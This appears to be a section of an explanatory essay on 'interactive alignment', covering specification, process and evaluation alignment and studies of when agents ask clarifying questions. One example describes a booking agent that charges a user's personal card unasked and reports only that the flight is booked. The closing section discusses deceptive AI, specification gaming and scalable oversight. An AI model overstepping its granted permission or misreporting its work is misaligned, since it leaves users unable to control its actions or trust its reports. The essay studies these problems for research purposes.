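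Participants expected an AI to follow instructions literally and miss their purpose. One feared that an AI told only to "use a database" would choose a powerful system that was very hard to maintain, whereas a human colleague would see that something simpler was enough. They also expected the AI to "steamroll" ahead when something was unclear. The participant with the disability review told the AI to wait for her approval before searching the literature, and later to raise doubtful cases every five to ten articles. Another participant demanded daily updates and then had to add that the AI could otherwise explore freely, a permission nobody put in writing for a human colleague.

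Even if people trusted an AI completely, they would probably still write more for it than for a colleague. Participants kept things short for colleagues partly because human attention is scarce. One would not hand a person 5,000 files but saw no reason to spare an AI. Another planned to have several pairs of agents compete, assuming that "their time is free". Petridis and colleagues note that employees of a large technology company rarely see the cost of computing.

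The participants wanted an AI that would question unclear goals and object to bad plans, but they liked not having to motivate it or worry about sounding rude, as they would with a person.

### Rough drafts, test runs and check-ins

Petridis and colleagues propose three changes to the way an AI starts and carries out long jobs. First, the AI would produce a rough draft, since people often recognise what they want only when they see it. For a literature review, this could be a list of themes to check the scope, or one finished paragraph to check the depth and tone. The user would correct the draft before the AI does the rest.

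They also suggest a test run, in which the AI does every stage of the job on a small scale. It might collect a handful of papers, group them into themes and write an outline. This could reveal that it cannot open an important archive, or that it skips a step the user cares about. Drafts and test runs fit two parts of the alignment framework that Terry and his co-authors had already proposed: agreeing on what to do and agreeing on how to do it.

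The third proposal is for the user and the AI to agree in advance on when the AI should check in. It might check in after finishing an outline, or when it finds relevant papers that no journal has published yet. While waiting for an answer about those papers, it could prepare one version of the argument with them and one without, so the user can compare the two.

The researchers did not build or test any of this, and nobody ran the specifications, so the study cannot show whether the longer ones would have produced better work or the shorter ones would have been enough. It records what experienced users at one company believed about the models of 2025. Asking people to write separate versions for a human and an AI may also have encouraged them to look for differences.

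### Whether agents now ask

Later experiments have tested one of those beliefs, that an AI will press on when it should stop and ask. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed important details from the instructions for tasks that agents could do, and let the agents question a simulated user who knew the answers. On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On tasks that used a range of software tools, the same three asked in 97%, 73% and 50%. "Steamrolling" fairly describes some models on some tasks, while GPT-5.2 often asked more than it needed to.

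Asking questions helped, but did not make up for everything missing from the instructions. On the software-tool tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% without asking and 78% when it could ask, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. It had solved all of them with complete instructions. Written guidance about check-ins also affected how often the model asked. Across 300 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the instructions described a user who was present and ready to answer, and 124 when they described a busy executive.

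Agents also need to ask early enough. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at fixed points during a job. On the software-tool tasks, agents that learned the goal after 10% of the work succeeded 78% of the time, against 40% for those that never learned it. Learning the goal 30% of the way through lowered the success rate to 50%, and by 70% the information no longer helped. Details such as which file to use stayed useful until about halfway. In a separate set of office tasks, counting only sessions where the models asked questions, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through. That is late to clear up a misunderstanding about the goal, which supports the idea of checking a rough draft first.

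Those models are now about a year old. Transcripts in *AM-Bench* (October 2026) show a newer OpenAI model asking which company's transactions to pick out and where to save the result. But *CONTRA* (October 2026) reports that methods that leave the decision to the model often miss necessary questions, and it offers an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code that looks for choices the user should make. Training can also help. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) learned to ask questions about 85.6% of vague instructions, and across vague and complete instructions it correctly judged whether to ask in about 84% of cases. If an agent misjudges roughly one instruction in six, people still have a good reason to write down when it should check in.

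## Why Terry calls this alignment: agreeing on the task, the method and the result

An AI that asks good questions can still do a task in a way its user would have refused, or produce a result the user can't judge. *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* treats both as alignment problems, along with the more familiar problem of getting an AI to understand a request. Terry wrote the paper with Chinmay Kulkarni, Martin Wattenberg, Lucas Dixon and Meredith Ringel Morris. They released it in October 2023 and revised it in September 2024 under the title *Interactive AI Alignment*.

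They start from a change in what users do. To brighten the sky in a photograph with ordinary software, a person selects the sky, finds the right menu and drags a slider. With generative AI, the person asks for a brighter sky and the AI works out the operations. The revision emphasises this change more, describing it as a move to a declarative style of interaction. *Urbanite* (2025), which describes a tool for analysing city data designed around Terry's framework, notes that describing an outcome makes it easier to get started but leaves users less sure what the system can do and whether it has understood them.

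Alignment researchers called part of this the "specification problem", the difficulty of getting an AI to interpret correctly what people want. GenLine's users had run into it while rewording their requests for code. The abstract of Terry's MIT CSAIL talk describes the goals of alignment researchers and interface designers as "not dissimilar". Developers usually work on alignment while training a model. Terry and his co-authors use "interactive alignment" to mean what happens afterwards, when a user brings the AI into line with a goal of their own. They limit the discussion to one person working with one AI.

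### Three agreements about a to-do app

Specification alignment is agreement on what the AI should do. In the paper's running example, someone types "Write a TODO app", which leaves out almost everything a programmer would need to know. The AI might reply that it will write a basic JavaScript and HTML app for adding and deleting items. A user who also wanted reminders can now see that they are missing. The user can also add constraints, such as that a beginner should be able to follow the code.

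Specification alignment covers only how the AI interprets the request. An image generator has poor specification alignment if it produces a beautiful street scene but leaves out the dog the user asked for. If it puts an ugly dog in the right place, it has interpreted the request correctly but drawn it badly.

Process alignment is agreement on how the AI should do the work. For the to-do app, the AI could list the code libraries and style it plans to use and let the user change them. Users may care how the work is done because of cost, safety or ethics. For example, someone might forbid the AI to reuse code from its training data without crediting the source. Users may also want to control individual steps, and AI Chains let them do this by editing one step of a chain.

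Evaluation alignment means helping the user check and understand the result. The AI could run the finished app in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where faulty code can do little harm, so the user can try adding and deleting items. It could also add comments to the code, summarise it in plain language or draw a diagram of its parts.

The user and the system do not always have to agree before work starts. A wrong guess does little harm when a coding assistant suggests a line the user can ignore, and correcting a finished draft is often quicker than perfecting the request. Terry and colleagues aim for an appropriate level of alignment, since a system that sought approval for every detail would be tiresome. When an action is expensive, dangerous or impossible to undo, they want the user to check the plan first. Guessing is also riskier on long jobs, which one participant in the 2026 specification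 study by Petridis and colleagues compared to steering a Mars rover, where a command to turn left takes 18 minutes to have any effect.

### A third gulf, and editable pseudocode

One of Norman's two gulfs comes before the user acts and the other after the system responds, so neither covers the machine's work in between. They were mostly enough for ordinary software, because the user chose the operations. An AI system determines its own steps, which may be nothing like a person's. A painter might start with a sketch, whereas a diffusion model, a common kind of image generator, starts with random visual noise and gradually turns it into a picture. Terry and colleagues call this difference the Process Gulf. Users have to bridge it whenever they want to control how the AI works.

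The 2023 version adds the Process Gulf to Norman's two gulfs. The revision matches one gulf to each kind of alignment. The Specification Gulf separates what the user wants from how the AI interprets the request, and the Validation Gulf separates the output from the user's judgement of whether it meets the goal. The Process Gulf is between these two.

One way to bridge the Process Gulf is to translate the model's operations into terms people already use. The paper's example is SMILY's sliders, which pathologists could use without seeing the underlying numbers.

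Terry and colleagues suggest a surrogate process when direct control is too hard to build. This is a simpler, editable way of producing the same output. Their example is a spreadsheet tool that Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) describe in *What It Wants Me To Say*. The user types a request, and an LLM writes code for it. The tool then uses fixed rules to turn the code into pseudocode, written as plain-language steps. Suppose the user asks for typical sales in each region and one step is to take the average. The user can change "average" to "median" and send the steps back, and the model writes new code from them. Participants in a study of the tool found the steps useful for understanding and debugging the code.

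The pseudocode helps with all three kinds of alignment. It shows how the AI interpreted "typical", gives the user a way to change the method and makes the result easier to judge. But it is a reconstruction, so its steps describe what the code does and not how the model came to write it. Some surrogates will also reproduce the original output only roughly. Surrogates are better suited to correcting a result than to investigating the AI that produced it.

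### Checking a result and understanding it

Terry and colleagues distinguish verifying an output from comprehending it, which they consider much harder. A user can verify that the to-do app adds and deletes items by trying it, but someone will have to understand the code to fix it later or add reminders.

Even a small output can be hard to understand. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo made a move, now known as Move 37, that experts first took for a mistake. Detailed analysis later showed it was excellent.

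Mathematical proofs illustrate both kinds of evaluation. Even verifying a proof can be hard. Terry and colleagues cite a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. A journal's 12 referees worked on it for four years and still could not certify all of the computer's calculations. Lean, a program that checks proofs, can do this checking if an AI writes its proof in a form Lean can read.

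Lean checks that every step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic, so a mathematician can rely on the theorem without reading the proof. Someone still has to study the proof to learn why the theorem is true or whether the same method would work on another problem. A person also has to confirm that the statement given to Lean is the one they wanted to prove, which is a matter of specification alignment.

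Most AI output can't be checked the way Lean checks proofs, and there may be far too much of it to read. Kahng, Tenney and colleagues (2024), including Terry and Dixon, built *LLM Comparator*, a visual tool for analysing side-by-side comparisons of model outputs. It is more useful to a developer choosing between two models than to someone checking a single answer.

### The needs of people who delegate long jobs

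Petridis and colleagues identified three user needs in the 2026 specification study. Terry worked on both this study and the earlier framework, but Petridis and colleagues do not relate the needs to the framework, so the comparison that follows is an interpretation.

The need they call "outcome alignment" is close to specification alignment but starts earlier. The to-do app's user already has a goal to communicate, whereas the study's participants said that people often begin a project without a clear picture of what they want, and hoped the AI would help them find out. "Feasibility assessment" resembles process alignment, since it covers the AI's plan, its tools, the resources it needs and how it will recover from errors. The remaining need, monitoring and check-ins, extends process alignment over hours or days.

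None of the three corresponds to evaluation alignment, probably because the study ended once people had written their specifications, so nobody had a result to judge. Some participants did prepare to judge one. For example, a researcher who wanted feedback on the novelty of his work told the AI to score it from 0 to 100 and explain its reasoning.

### Alignment in both directions

People also change as they use AI. They may start looking up a chatbot's references after discovering that it invents them, or stop checking its answers after ten good ones. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that alignment research has mostly overlooked this. They reviewed more than 400 papers, mainly from January 2019 to January 2024, and found that much of the work treated alignment as a fixed, one-way task of fitting AI to people. Their bidirectional view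 adds helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI. Terry is one of more than 20 authors and had an advisory role. A later version appeared as a position paper at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

Shen and colleagues quote Terry and his co-authors' definition of alignment, and Terry's 2024 revision in turn takes up the two-way view. That view may help explain why "evaluation support" in the 2023 version became "evaluation alignment" in the revision. The 2023 version used "support" because helping a user assess an output does not align the AI or its actions with anything. The new term makes more sense if alignment includes what people learn about the AI.

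Terry's framework aligns an AI with the outcome a user intends, whereas Shen and colleagues choose human values, meaning what people morally ought to do, as defined by individuals or society. They choose values partly because a person can intend something harmful. For example, a fraudster who wants a convincing fake invoice could agree with an AI on the task and the method, then check the result with its help. All three parts of interactive alignment would succeed, so the victim would need some other protection.

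Interest in the two-way view has grown quickly. A 2025 workshop on it received more than 100 submissions, according to *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026). *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) combines this view with Terry's framework and applies the result to agents. It adds adaptation (what an agent should carry over from past work with a user) and recalibration (how people adjust their trust and expectations) to his three parts. Long and Chilton warn that people can adapt in the wrong direction. For example, a traveller may come to expect a booking agent to remember a preferred airport when it cannot reliably do so.

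### Usability under another name?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object to the word "alignment". People have always needed to tell machines what to do and see whether it worked, and nobody would call a badly labelled thermostat misaligned. Long and Chilton, who support the new vocabulary, acknowledge that HCI researchers have studied closely related questions for decades under other names. They describe their own work partly as translating those older ideas into the language of AI alignment.

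The thermostat comparison stops being accurate when a system chooses its own means. In one of Long and Chilton's examples, a user asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent charges the user's personal card, which is saved on the booking page, and reports only that the flight is booked. The agent understood the request and completed the task, but it treated permission to book as permission to decide who pays. Alignment researchers have long worried about AI that reaches the right goal with an unwanted side effect, and this is a small case of that problem. A pause for confirmation would have prevented it, but a clearer booking form would not have.

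Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make a different case for the framework in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They argue that a model can give correct answers and still leave users unable to direct or check it. For example, two clinics could use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One relays the model's first reply, while the other has the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing the model alone cannot show this difference.

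Vishwarupe and colleagues turned Terry's three parts into scoring criteria, added five more from other research and had two trained coders apply them to 16 benchmarks, standard tests that developers use to compare models. None of the 16 measured whether a model helps users check its answers. Only one, a test of agents that use software tools, earned even partial credit for measuring whether users can steer the process. Some gaps were likely because the criteria came largely from human-computer interaction (HCI) research. They accept that criteria from another tradition would produce a different audit, but say it would complement theirs.

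They also tested three models on medical, legal and technical questions, most of which left out something important. One set of instructions told the models to state their uncertainty and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Coders rated how well each reply helped with checking, from 0 to 2. On the incomplete questions, these instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. Each average covers only 12 replies, and no users tried to check the answers, so the experiment does not show that the advice would have helped them. It does suggest that designers cannot assume instructions that work with one model will work with another.

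Interfaces also affect alignment in the older sense, because developers train models on people's judgements of their output. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, points out that researchers often treat the screens used to collect those judgements as a minor detail. One of the tools Shi describes, DxHF, breaks two competing answers into separate claims and links the similar ones, so people can compare the answers point by point. A rater who misses an error may reward the model for it, which then affects everyone who uses the model.

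These arguments justify calling part of the framework alignment. Agreeing on the method and helping people judge output they struggle to assess both address recognised alignment problems. But a clearer way to tell an AI that a to-do app needs reminders is good usability, and calling it alignment adds little.

### What the framework sets aside

Terry and colleagues leave out deceptive AI, most wider questions of safety, and specification gaming, in which an AI uses a loophole to satisfy the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. Vishwarupe and colleagues link specification gaming to specification alignment, since an AI that asks what the user means has to guess less about the goal. Asking helps when the AI has misunderstood, but does little about an AI that exploits a loophole despite having all the information it needs.

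Deception is a harder problem, because many of the framework's remedies rely on the AI to restate the request, describe its plan and explain its output. A deceptive AI could do all three convincingly, and the user might feel more in control than before. Independent checks are safer. A user can run the to-do app to see whether the delete button works, and Lean applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. But running the app would probably not reveal that it also sends the user's list to a stranger.

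The revision also concedes that with very capable systems the gulfs may be impossible to close completely. Users might have to judge work that no person could fully follow. Alignment researchers call supervising such systems scalable oversight, and the 2023 paper discusses some of their proposals. One is to train AI assistants that each help a person evaluate part of a job. Someone judging an AI-written novel, for example, could read summaries of how each character develops instead of the whole book. The reader would then depend on the assistants to notice inconsistencies, such as a dead character reappearing in a later chapter.
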